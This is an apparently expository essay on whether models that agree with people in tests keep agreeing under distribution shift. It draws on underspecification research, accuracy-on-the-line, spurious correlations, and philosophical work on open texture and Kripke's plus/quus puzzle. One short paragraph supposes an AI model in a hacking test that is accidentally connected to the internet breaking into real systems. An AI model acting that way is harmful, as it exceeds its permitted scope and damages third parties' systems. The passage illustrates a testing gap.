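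So this position still depends on which inputs are chosen, but it lets a company learn more from the inputs it already has. Behavioural tests that separate candidate models can do some of this without looking inside the model, but they need an input on which the candidates differ. With a swap, the company can use a cow and a tractor to learn something about how the model treats statues, as long as somebody has thought to ask whether being alive makes a difference.

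## Do models that agree in tests agree in deployment?

Most companies can't inspect a model reliably enough to predict its answers, so they test it. They compare its answers with people's on the inputs they have, then use it on new ones. Machine-learning researchers call a difference between these two sets of inputs a *distribution shift*. The worst-case result min(1, *Mε*) gives the highest disagreement a shift could produce, but not the usual amount.

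Experimental results on this question seem to conflict. In some experiments, models with nearly identical test scores behaved very differently on new inputs, while in others, test scores predicted performance on new inputs almost perfectly.

### Structural failure and underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model can do well in tests but badly in deployment (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020; journal version 2022).

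One is *structural failure*, where the model with the best test score has to use a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in some settings that matter. Their example is a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions, which Winkler and others studied in 2019. Doctors had drawn ink markings around lesions they judged cancerous, and the network relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. But a clinic that uses the network to help with a diagnosis will photograph skin that nobody has marked yet.

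The other is *underspecification*, where a training procedure could return many models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the cow company's training and test pictures contain no statues. A model that marks anything cow-shaped then gets the same score as one that marks only living cows, so the score gives the company no reason to prefer the second. Which one it gets depends on arbitrary details such as the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices a training program makes.

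We can tell a structural problem from underspecification by training the same kind of model several times with different seeds. A structural problem should show up in every copy, while underspecification should make the copies differ on new inputs even though their test scores match.

### What early case counts leave open

D'Amour and colleagues begin with an epidemic, because the mathematics is simple enough to follow in full. A standard model divides a population of *N* people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who are infectious (*I*) and those who have recovered (*R*). The rate of transmission is *β*, and people stay infectious for *D* days on average. The numbers change as follows:

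d*S*/d*t* = −*β*(*I*/*N*)*S*

d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*I*/*N*)*S* − *I*/*D*

d*R*/d*t* = *I*/*D*

Early in the epidemic almost nobody has had the disease, so *S* is close to *N* and the middle equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (*β* − 1/*D*)*I*

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. The early counts determine this difference but not *β* or *D* separately. In the table below, all three pairs of *β* and *D* give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so cases double about every three and a half days. The last column gives the model's peak, *N*(1 − (1 + ln *βD*)/*βD*), for a population of one million.

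| *β* (per day) | *D* (days) | *β* − 1/*D* | Most people infectious at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | about 15,000 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | about 300,000 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | about 478,000 |

A health service could cope with the first epidemic much more easily than the third, but a forecaster with only the early counts couldn't tell them apart. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs that fitted the early counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting program returned depended on the starting value of *D*. The data were simulated from these exact equations, so the differences weren't caused by using the wrong form of model.

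Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence. Studies of patients can show how long people stay infectious, and surveys of contacts provide some information about transmission.

### A thousand genetic scores

The same ambiguity appears in real medical data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Many of these variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. In the population that supplied the data, it makes little difference which one they keep, because a variant that merely accompanies the causal one predicts the trait about as well, just as having a heart predicts having a kidney. In another population, the two variants may occur together less often.

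D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye. The scores differed only in which genetic variant represented each cluster of correlated variants. All did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British".

The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking in both groups and 0 would mean no relation. Some of the 1,000 scores also worked acceptably in the other group, but nobody could have identified them from their British results. A popular program's standard choice of variants did slightly better than the random choices on British data, but no better than them on the other group.

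### Copies that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues evaluated neural networks with *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to check one required behaviour rather than drawn at random from the training distribution. A stress test may compare subgroups, alter all the inputs in the same way, or change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, differed only in the random seeds used to train them. On the standard test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

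The copies were also tested on ObjectNet, a stress test that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Their scores averaged 25.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Despite these similar scores, two copies gave different answers on an average of 50.9 percent of the pictures, compared with 24.5 percent of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Copies of a larger classifier disagreed less often, but their disagreement also rose, from 9.4 percent on the ordinary pictures to 25.3 percent on ObjectNet.

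Even bigger differences can appear when a test targets one shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They then tested the copies on pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "The doctor visited the lawyer." On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent.

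A copy can get every such pair wrong by assuming that one sentence follows from another if it contains the same words. That assumption is usually right in the training data. BERT is a very weak model by current standards, and the experiment matters now mainly because it shows how much copies can differ even when their test scores are within 1.2 points of each other.

D'Amour and colleagues confirmed that results on this stress test vary with the seed, and found that BERT copies with similar accuracy differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. One task was to score how similar two sentences were, such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". For each copy, the researchers compared how strongly its scores linked each profession with women to the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some copies and 0.7 for others, and was largely unrelated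 to their accuracy on the main task.

Differences in test error between copies of a model can come partly from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. For the smaller one, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, which would have been about 0.21 points with unlimited test data. For the larger one, the standard deviation would have fallen only from 2.24 to 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation was real. The effect of test set size is too small to explain a range from 0 to 66 percent.

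Small real differences between seeds still make it hard to say which of two methods is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated medical-imaging studies in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, assuming that scores vary by 1 percentage point between seeds. A 1-point advantage for one method was then likely to be a false alarm, however large the test set, and an advantage had to exceed 3 points to be convincing. They estimated this variation from datasets of a few hundred cases and expect it to be lower for larger datasets.

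### Adding what the data leave out

When several models fit the data equally well, people can sometimes choose among them by saying what they expect. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 patients to study models that predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer.

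Doctors expect that a more advanced stage of cancer will never improve the forecast if everything else stays the same. Two kinds of model trained on the same records broke this rule in different ways. Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians which features should change the forecast in only one direction, and added their answers to the training procedure as constraints. The constrained models matched the doctors' expectations without performing worse.

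This is good evidence of underspecification, because the constraints should have lowered the test score if the failure were structural. Using constraints is like the epidemiologists' use of patient studies. But a constraint, like a list of conditions, only helps with a difference that somebody has thought of.

### Accuracy on the line

There is also evidence on the other side. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared how more than 3,000 models performed on familiar and new data. The models included simple nearest-neighbour classifiers and the best image networks of the time.

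For each shift, the researchers plotted every model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on one axis and its accuracy on new data on the other. The points often fell almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are constants for each shift, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This inverse stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so the step from 98 to 99 percent becomes larger than the step from 58 to 59.

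In one case, 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, were tested on newly collected pictures of the same kinds. The line accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in their transformed scores. For satellite images from later years, with each model scored on the region where it did worst, the line accounted for 98.4 percent.

A model on the line can still lose accuracy on new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for the fresh CIFAR-10 pictures. A model with 95 percent accuracy on the familiar pictures would get about 88 percent on the fresh ones, and a model with 90 percent would get about 81. The loss is considerable, but a company could plan for it. Accuracy here is agreement with the labels people gave, so the line relates *P*(*f* ≠ *h*) under the old distribution to the same quantity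 under the new one.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They consider two classes of input that form round clouds of points in *d*-dimensional space, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. A shift may move the clouds closer together, spread them out, and push them in a random direction. When *d* is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary, so the push hardly affects the classifier's accuracy. The other changes affect all such classifiers in a regular way. They prove that departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*.

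The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction, the line can disappear. D'Amour and colleagues show this for a simple kind of network. They compute a small shift aimed at one trained network, which roughly triples that network's error but hardly affects another network with the same test error.

The line and the seed experiments conflict less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely differing quality, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same test score. Over so narrow a range, even a little scatter is enough to hide a line. The line also describes only overall scores, so two models can have the same scores and still disagree about half the pictures, as the copies did on ObjectNet.

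### Where the line breaks

Some exceptions can't be explained this way. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, which differ in how they stain and photograph their slides. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

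Artificial noise can also make the line fit poorly. When the researchers added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line accounted for only 44 percent of the variation. When the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the pictures, the line accounted for 93 percent. The researchers' theory predicts this difference.

Mistakes in the training labels can even reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colours were a misleading clue. The networks that did better on familiar data also did better on new data when few labels were wrong, but did worse on new data when many were. The reversal occurs when networks fit the wrong labels exactly, and stopping the training early can prevent it.

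### Agreement between models

To use the line, a company needs to know its slope and intercept, and measuring those normally takes labelled data from the new setting. If the cow company had labelled pictures from the farm-shop district, it could measure its model's accuracy there directly.

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate accuracy on new data without labels for it. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on familiar data and on new data. When the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data fall on a line, their rates of agreement do too, with almost the same slope and intercept. The company could therefore run a group of networks on unlabelled pictures from both places, fit a line to their agreement rates, and use it to convert each network's known accuracy into an estimate for the new place. Where this pattern held, the estimates were off by 2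 percentage points or less on average.

Testers can also sometimes detect when the method fails. On Camelyon17, a line accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in accuracy and 23 percent of the variation in agreement. Testers can measure agreement without labels, so they could see from its poor fit that the estimate was unreliable. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, don't show the matching slopes, and nobody has fully explained why neural networks do.

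The method can fail when networks share a mistake. If every network labels statues at farm shops as cows, the networks agree on every statue, and the method overestimates their accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found an overestimate of this kind. Agreement followed accuracy almost exactly without a spurious correlation, but with one, both formed crescent-shaped curves. The agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so the models agreed with one another more often than with the labels.

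Networks that share an origin are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Many developers now take a large model trained by somebody else and adjust it slightly for their own task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether agreement between models adjusted from the same starting point could be used to estimate their accuracy on new data. Models that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples agreed too often, and the method worked reliably only when each model began with a different random final layer. For questions about Reddit posts, the estimates were then off by an average of 3.5 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for models that differed in the order of their examples. Combining language models with different starting points also gave good estimates.

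### Did the benchmarks produce the line?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line isn't evidence that spurious correlations do little harm. A model that exploits such a correlation should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on new data, but they say most popular test sets don't include the shifts that would cause the loss. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that the line disappears when these hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still had the line. They suggest building better test sets around events that change the data from outside, such as a pandemic.

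Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article on the paper, illustrates the problem using cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. A model could learn to call any animal on grass a cow. Pictures from new pastures and new deserts would count as a distribution shift, but the model would still do well on them. The mistake would show only in pictures that break the pattern, such as one of a cow on a beach.

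This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from the line that spurious correlations are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common in deployment. Keeping only the datasets without a line is also selective, and we would still need to know how often cows appear on beaches in the images a deployed model receives.

Later the same year, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined subsets of the existing datasets. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which test inputs each model got right. They then used a program to search for a large subset of the new data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse.

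In one task, models had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal. Across all 71,433 images from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the new images, or 77 percent, it was −0.60. Both figures can be true because a correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between models are. If one model is 1 point worse than another on 77 percent of the images and 10 points better on the rest, it is about 1.5 points better overall.

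The size of these subsets varied a great deal:

| Test data | Images or comments in all | Largest subset with a clearly negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

A program that searches thousands of images for a pattern may find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the correlations on models that the search hadn't used. The negative correlations held, though they were weaker when those models had a different kind of architecture. Random subsets of the images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The negative correlations are therefore probably real for the images the search selected.

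Whether they matter depends on whether a hospital could receive such a subset. The program chose images based on the models' errors, which don't determine which patients a hospital sees. But the subset also differed somewhat from the full set in recognisable ways. For example, 68 percent of its images had a label for certain conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61 percent of all the images.

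Salaudeen and colleagues mention an opposing view, that a correlation shouldn't count as spurious if it helps on the new data as a whole. They reply that some correlations, such as the one between gender and occupation, hold almost everywhere, so a model can use them and score well on both old and new data while treating a particular group badly. Supporters of the distribution-weighted and stated-range criteria have the same dispute. They can accept the same correlations, 0.86 and −0.60, and disagree about which should decide whether a model is good enough.

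### Large models

Large models may handle shifts better because wider training data leaves fewer inputs new to them, but the evidence supports this only in part. The larger classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test. Its copies still varied in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points on pictures with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

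Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that learn from both pictures and text, without training them further on the tasks. On the subsets where ordinary networks had negative correlations, these models had positive ones, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. The models may have seen all of these public images during training, or all of the images may have been equally new to them, in which case there was no shift to measure.

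Free-form answers are also harder to check. A misleading feature can affect a description that a model writes in its own words, but somebody has to judge whether the description contains the resulting mistake. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which studies spurious correlations in large models of this kind, uses only multiple-choice questions because they make it easier to find out why a model chose a wrong answer.

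Better language models tend to do better on all kinds of data, so models' scores on any two tests will usually be correlated. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this as a trivial source of correlation. It proposes predicting each model's score on new data from its score on familiar data, then comparing only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. This comparison is more relevant to concepts because it tests whether a model that handles one kind of unusual input better than expected will also handle another. D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT's results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so passing one test was little evidence of passing another.

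### What the shift changes

Most of these results can be explained by what the shift changes. Fog makes every cow harder to see, so all models lose accuracy and the better ones mostly stay ahead. But a fibreglass cow at every gate affects only models that mark anything cow-shaped as a cow. Ordinary test pictures can't show which models do this, because the shortcut gives the right answer on those pictures.

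Models that agree in tests tend to keep agreeing when a shift affects them all in much the same way, and tend to stop agreeing when it breaks a correlation that held in the test data and that some of them rely on. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy on new data and found that they failed when the proportions of subgroups changed and a strong spurious correlation linked the subgroups to the labels. When the subgroups were categories of object, with no strong spurious correlation, the methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

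If a tester knows which correlation will change, the resulting loss of accuracy can be quite predictable. Suppose one hospital sends mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones, so a model can partly predict illness by recognising the hospital. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied what happens when this kind of correlation between source and label changes. Across five training runs, the size of the change was a good guide to the model's accuracy on its worst-off group in new data, which fell roughly in a straight line as the new data moved away from the training data. Worst-group accuracy on familiar data wasn't a good guide. The cow company could likewise test its model with different shares of statues and estimate the loss for each, but only if it had already thought of statues.

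An input that people have considered and ruled out can still occur. Suppose a company tests an AI model's hacking skills in what is meant to be a simulation, and tells the model that nothing in it is real. If a misconfiguration connects the model to the internet, the model may break into real systems. Anyone who had estimated the input distribution from the test design would have given those systems a probability of zero.

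## Do people have answers for unusual cases, and do models share them?

A model can be wrong about a new picture only if there is a right answer. The cow statue has one, because nearly everyone who walked up to it would say it isn't a cow. The mechanical cow covered in real hide is a harder case. Someone may know exactly how it works and still hesitate, and if they have no answer, it is unclear what model output would count as agreement.

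### Cases that words leave open

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of words *open texture* in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the other facts determine whether it applies. In Waismann's example, somebody says there is a cat next door, and we go in, see the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine which.

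Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already apply it inconsistently to ordinary things, and they could fix that by agreeing on a sharper rule. People apply "gold" consistently, but somebody might discover a substance that passes every chemical test for gold and also gives off a new kind of radiation. No rule can cover every such discovery, because nobody can foresee them all.

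Vague cases can therefore be common in the input distribution *P*, while open-texture cases are usually rare or absent. Open-texture cases mainly cause problems for the support-wide criterion, as does Carnap's creature halfway between a man and a lion.

In *Other Minds*, Austin (1946) imagines that we carefully check a bird and find that it is a real goldfinch, and then it explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thinks we wouldn't know what to say ("Words literally fail us"), and that we wouldn't conclude we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

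Austin treats a stuffed goldfinch differently, because there are recognised ways of finding out whether a bird is stuffed. The cow statue is like the stuffed bird, so a model that marks it as a cow has made an ordinary mistake, which the open texture of words doesn't excuse.

Austin's account of knowledge also fits the idea of a stated range. On his view, to know that a bird is a goldfinch, we need enough evidence to rule out the alternatives that matter for present purposes. Anyone who objects that the evidence isn't enough has to say what is missing, for instance evidence that rules out woodpeckers, which also have red heads.

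Many philosophers would reply that speakers don't need to have the answer. On their view, people use "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary gold, and leave it to scientists to find out what that nature is. Whether the radiating substance is gold would then depend on its underlying nature, not on what people were inclined to call it, so a model could be right about it when every living person was wrong.

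Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this view, but they say it applies only to worlds sufficiently like ours, and that it is hard to say what makes a word one for which we defer to science. How people classify things also depends on what they are doing. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Biology would probably settle that a mechanical cow isn't a cow, but no science will settle which odd objects are chairs.

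Another criticism, made in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that Waismann didn't satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The difference matters when testing a model. If we merely can't tell whether the gigantic creature is a cat, further investigation might show that the model was right, but if nothing makes it a cat or a non-cat, there is no correct answer to find.

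Some descriptions don't describe a case at all. We can imagine levitating a feather by thought, even though it's impossible, but levitating a feather with the number five gives us nothing to imagine. A tester can leave such descriptions out of *S*, because they supply no input on which a person and a model could differ.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's best-known puzzle, published in 1982, is about cases where people feel completely sure of the answer. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and we now ask for 68 + 57. They say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, *quus*:

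*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, the answer that fits their past use of the word is 5. Counting zero, there are 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums of two whole numbers below 57, and the person could have done all of them correctly without producing any evidence against quus.

Kripke's puzzle resembles Goodman's "grue", but Kripke asked what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus, whereas Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports.

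A natural reply, in the spirit of Carnap's answer to Quine, is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke saw two main difficulties with using dispositions as the standard. The first is that some numbers are so long that a person would die before they finished reading them, so the person has no disposition to give any particular sum for them. A function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything the person would ever say.

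The second difficulty is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is adding badly, but if their dispositions fixed what they meant, they would be correctly computing a different function. Counting only the answers they would give if they made no errors requires already knowing that they meant addition, because otherwise we can't say which answers are errors.

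Defining *h*(*x*) as a person's considered answer when they have a clear view risks the same circularity. If someone calls a statue a cow at dusk, we disregard their answer because we think daylight is better for recognising cows, which already assumes something about what "cow" means. This does little harm here, since the person will correct themselves in the morning, but people may disagree about which conditions give a clear view of whether something is "unfair".

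Kripke's sceptical argument doesn't favour either side of the debate over actual and possible inputs. If nothing about a person determines the right answer for a case they have never met, then the support-wide criterion has no standard for the statue on the seabed, and the distribution-weighted criterion has none for the 501st picture, which is also new to them. Anyone who measures disagreement has to assume that people's past use of a word extends to some new cases, and the practical problem is to find out which.

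### How much people vary

People's answers can also differ. *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition* (2007) discusses an earlier experiment in which 40 students rated items' membership in various categories from −3 to +3, where a positive number meant that the item was a member. Olives received a membership weight of 0.5 for "fruits", 0.1 for "vegetables" and 0.8 for "fruits or vegetables".

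If we read these weights as the share of students who said yes, no set of 40 consistent yes-or-no concepts could have produced them. Anyone who counts an olive as a fruit or as a vegetable should also accept it as a "fruit or vegetable", and nobody else should, so the last figure should be at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. At least a fifth of the students must have accepted the combination after rejecting both of its parts. For ashtrays, the combination's weight was too low, at 0.25 for "house furnishings or furniture" compared with 0.7 for "house furnishings" alone.

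One person's answers can also vary. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives a rug as a doubtful case of furniture and says people may change their minds about such items from day to day. So even a single person's *h* may not be a fixed function near the edge of a category.

We can work out what this variation does to a comparison with a model. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of people who answer yes to an input *x*. A model that also answers yes agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability *p*(*x*), and a model that answers no agrees with probability 1 − *p*(*x*). The highest agreement any yes-or-no model can reach on *x* is therefore

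max(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))

Mismatch is easiest to measure where people are unanimous. If everyone calls the thing in a picture a cow, the limit on a model's score is 1, and a model that answers "no cow" scores 0. If half of people call an olive a fruit, the limit is 0.5, and the model scores 0.5 whatever it says, so neither answer is a mismatch with people in general. If people have no answer for *x*, as with the exploding goldfinch, then *p*(*x*) has no value and *f*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*) is neither true nor false.

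If people split evenly on a case, a model can still match that split, provided it is stable. A model that can answer with a probability could predict that about half of people would call an olive a fruit, and that prediction would be right or wrong.

A badly designed test can make a lack of opinion, as with the exploding goldfinch, look like disagreement, as with the olive. If ten people have no view about the goldfinch but have to choose an answer, they may guess and split five to five. Letting people say they are unsure, or asking them again a week later, would help to tell the two apart.

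### When the features of a concept separate

Open texture sometimes shows up in ordinary life. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually brought it up. Technology has made it possible to split these roles among three women, and Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother.

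Waismann imagined something similar happening to time. Suppose the number of hourglasses that ran out in a day kept changing, and no other pair of clocks kept a constant ratio either. We would then have several incompatible ways of measuring time, and our present use of the word "time" wouldn't determine which, if any, was correct.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering* when it happens to an AI system. The system learns a concept from features that go together in its training data, then encounters a situation where they don't. In the farm-shop district, for example, being cow-shaped no longer goes with being alive. Armstrong proposes a remedy called *concept extrapolation*, in which the system detects that the features have separated, works out the different ways the concept could extend to the new situation, and either asks people which one they want or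 acts cautiously until that is clear.

This is better than retraining after a mistake, because the system flags an unusual case before acting on it. The cow model would flag the first statue as cow-shaped but possibly not alive, and a person would supply the answer. But the model can do this only if it represents both being cow-shaped and being alive.

The effect of asking people also depends on whether they already have an answer. They know what to say about the statue, so the system can learn their concept from their reply. They may not know what to say about the three mothers. As Shapiro and Roberts describe it, a community can then decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Each of these changes the concept and usually leaves some other case open. A system that extended "mother" by itself would be making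 a decision that people hadn't yet made, so its answer would neither match nor fail to match a human concept.

### Questions with obvious answers

People have settled answers to many questions that nobody has asked them. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) tested models on such questions, including "Is an olive a vehicle?" They argue that a model can answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling its training data, but that people rarely write about whether olives are vehicles, so a model has to work that out from whatever concept of a vehicle it has.

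They took everyday objects and their categories from a classic psychological study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis. They asked models and people about each object's own category and the categories it didn't belong to. Some models put "words" in categories like "vehicles" and "clothing", classed several vegetables as fruit, and counted objects from other categories as weapons.

Calling some vegetables fruit is the weakest evidence of a mismatch, because the model may be using a sense of the word that people also use. Botanists count tomatoes as fruit, and the students who rated olives disagreed among themselves. It is much harder to find a literal sense of "vehicle" that covers words. The mismatch over weapons matters most in practice, because a system that counts household objects as weapons would apply an instruction about weapons quite differently. Rane and colleagues show that mismatches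 like these lead to problematic behaviour when a model acts on its categories.

People also agree closely about the typical colours of things. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) uses a task from a board game in which players match words to squares on a colour grid. The table lists some of the words on which people had a high consensus score.

| Word | Human consensus | People's colour | Models' colour |
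|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.90 | yellow | yellow |
| Pumpkin | 0.86 | orange | orange |
| Pig | 0.89 | pink | pink |
| Apple | 0.89 | red | blue |
| Axolotl | 0.89 | pink | blue |
| Egg | 0.90 | orange | yellow |

The models chose exactly the same blue square for the apple and the axolotl. The study describes this square as a default that models used for various words, whatever the thing's real colour. The answers are wrong, but they probably don't come from a belief that apples are blue. The models may have had trouble connecting some words to the grid. As with stated reasons, an answer that differs from people's can have several causes, and only some of them involve the concept being tested.

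### Chess with the pieces shuffled

A tester can also keep the concept and change its context. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) did this with a neural network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They wanted to know whether it represents ideas that human players use, such as the knight outpost (a square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away) and control of the centre.

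Researchers compared standard chess with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The rules and the strategic ideas stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. Experts chose and labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, with 40 clear examples of each of six concepts. A strong human player should therefore recognise an outpost in these positions as easily as in an ordinary game.

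The researchers didn't ask the network any questions. They recorded its internal activations and trained *probes*, small programs that try to tell from the activations whether a position shows a given concept. For the simplest probes, this means looking for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *r*(with the concept) > *v* · *r*(without it)

where *r* is the list of activations at one layer of the network. They trained the probes on standard chess and then tested them on both kinds of position.

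| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

These figures are for the most accurate of the three kinds of probe. In Lomasov and colleagues' detailed results, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe and six concepts, with an average of about 7.6. This is smaller than the overall drop of 10 to 20 percent that they describe.

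They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns more than on abstract understanding. That may be right, and it would fit the network's play, which drops to near amateur level in Chess960. But the probes were also trained only on standard positions, so they may have learned shortcuts of their own.

Training new probes on Chess960 alone didn't restore the accuracy, which suggests that the drop comes partly from the network. But those probes had only 240 training positions, and a probe with so few examples would do worse even if the network represented the concepts perfectly.

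The concepts also became harder to detect in the later layers, even though these are closer to the network's choice of move. Accuracy was about 70 to 85 percent in the early layers and typically 50 to 65 percent by the fifteenth of 18. The early layers are close to a plain description of the board, so a probe may be computing the concept from it. If so, the early results are weak evidence of what the network uses to play, and the later results suggest that it doesn't use the human concepts in any form these probes can detect.

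### Pictures that divide models

The clearest test of unanimous cases uses pictures that didn't exist before the experiment. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four image classifiers trained to be *adversarially robust*, which means that small changes to a photograph should rarely change the classifier's answer. Here, a small change is one that shifts each pixel's brightness by at most 4 steps out of 255. In effect, developers had trained the models on a stated range of conditions, covering ordinary photographs and everything very close to them.

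To make each picture, the researchers chose two of the four models and two categories, such as "lion" and "container ship". A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one model classified the picture in the first category and the other classified it in the second, both with high confidence. The researchers made 1,008 pictures this way. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two categories and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

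People mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the other nine people who judged a picture predicted a person's answer about 86 percent of the time. The pictures had been built to make the models disagree with each other, and those models matched people's answers only 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Even on the pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the models' agreement with people ranged from 45.3 to 54.5 percent. Luck can't explain the unanimous pictures, because ten people guessing would all agree on only about 1 picture in 500.

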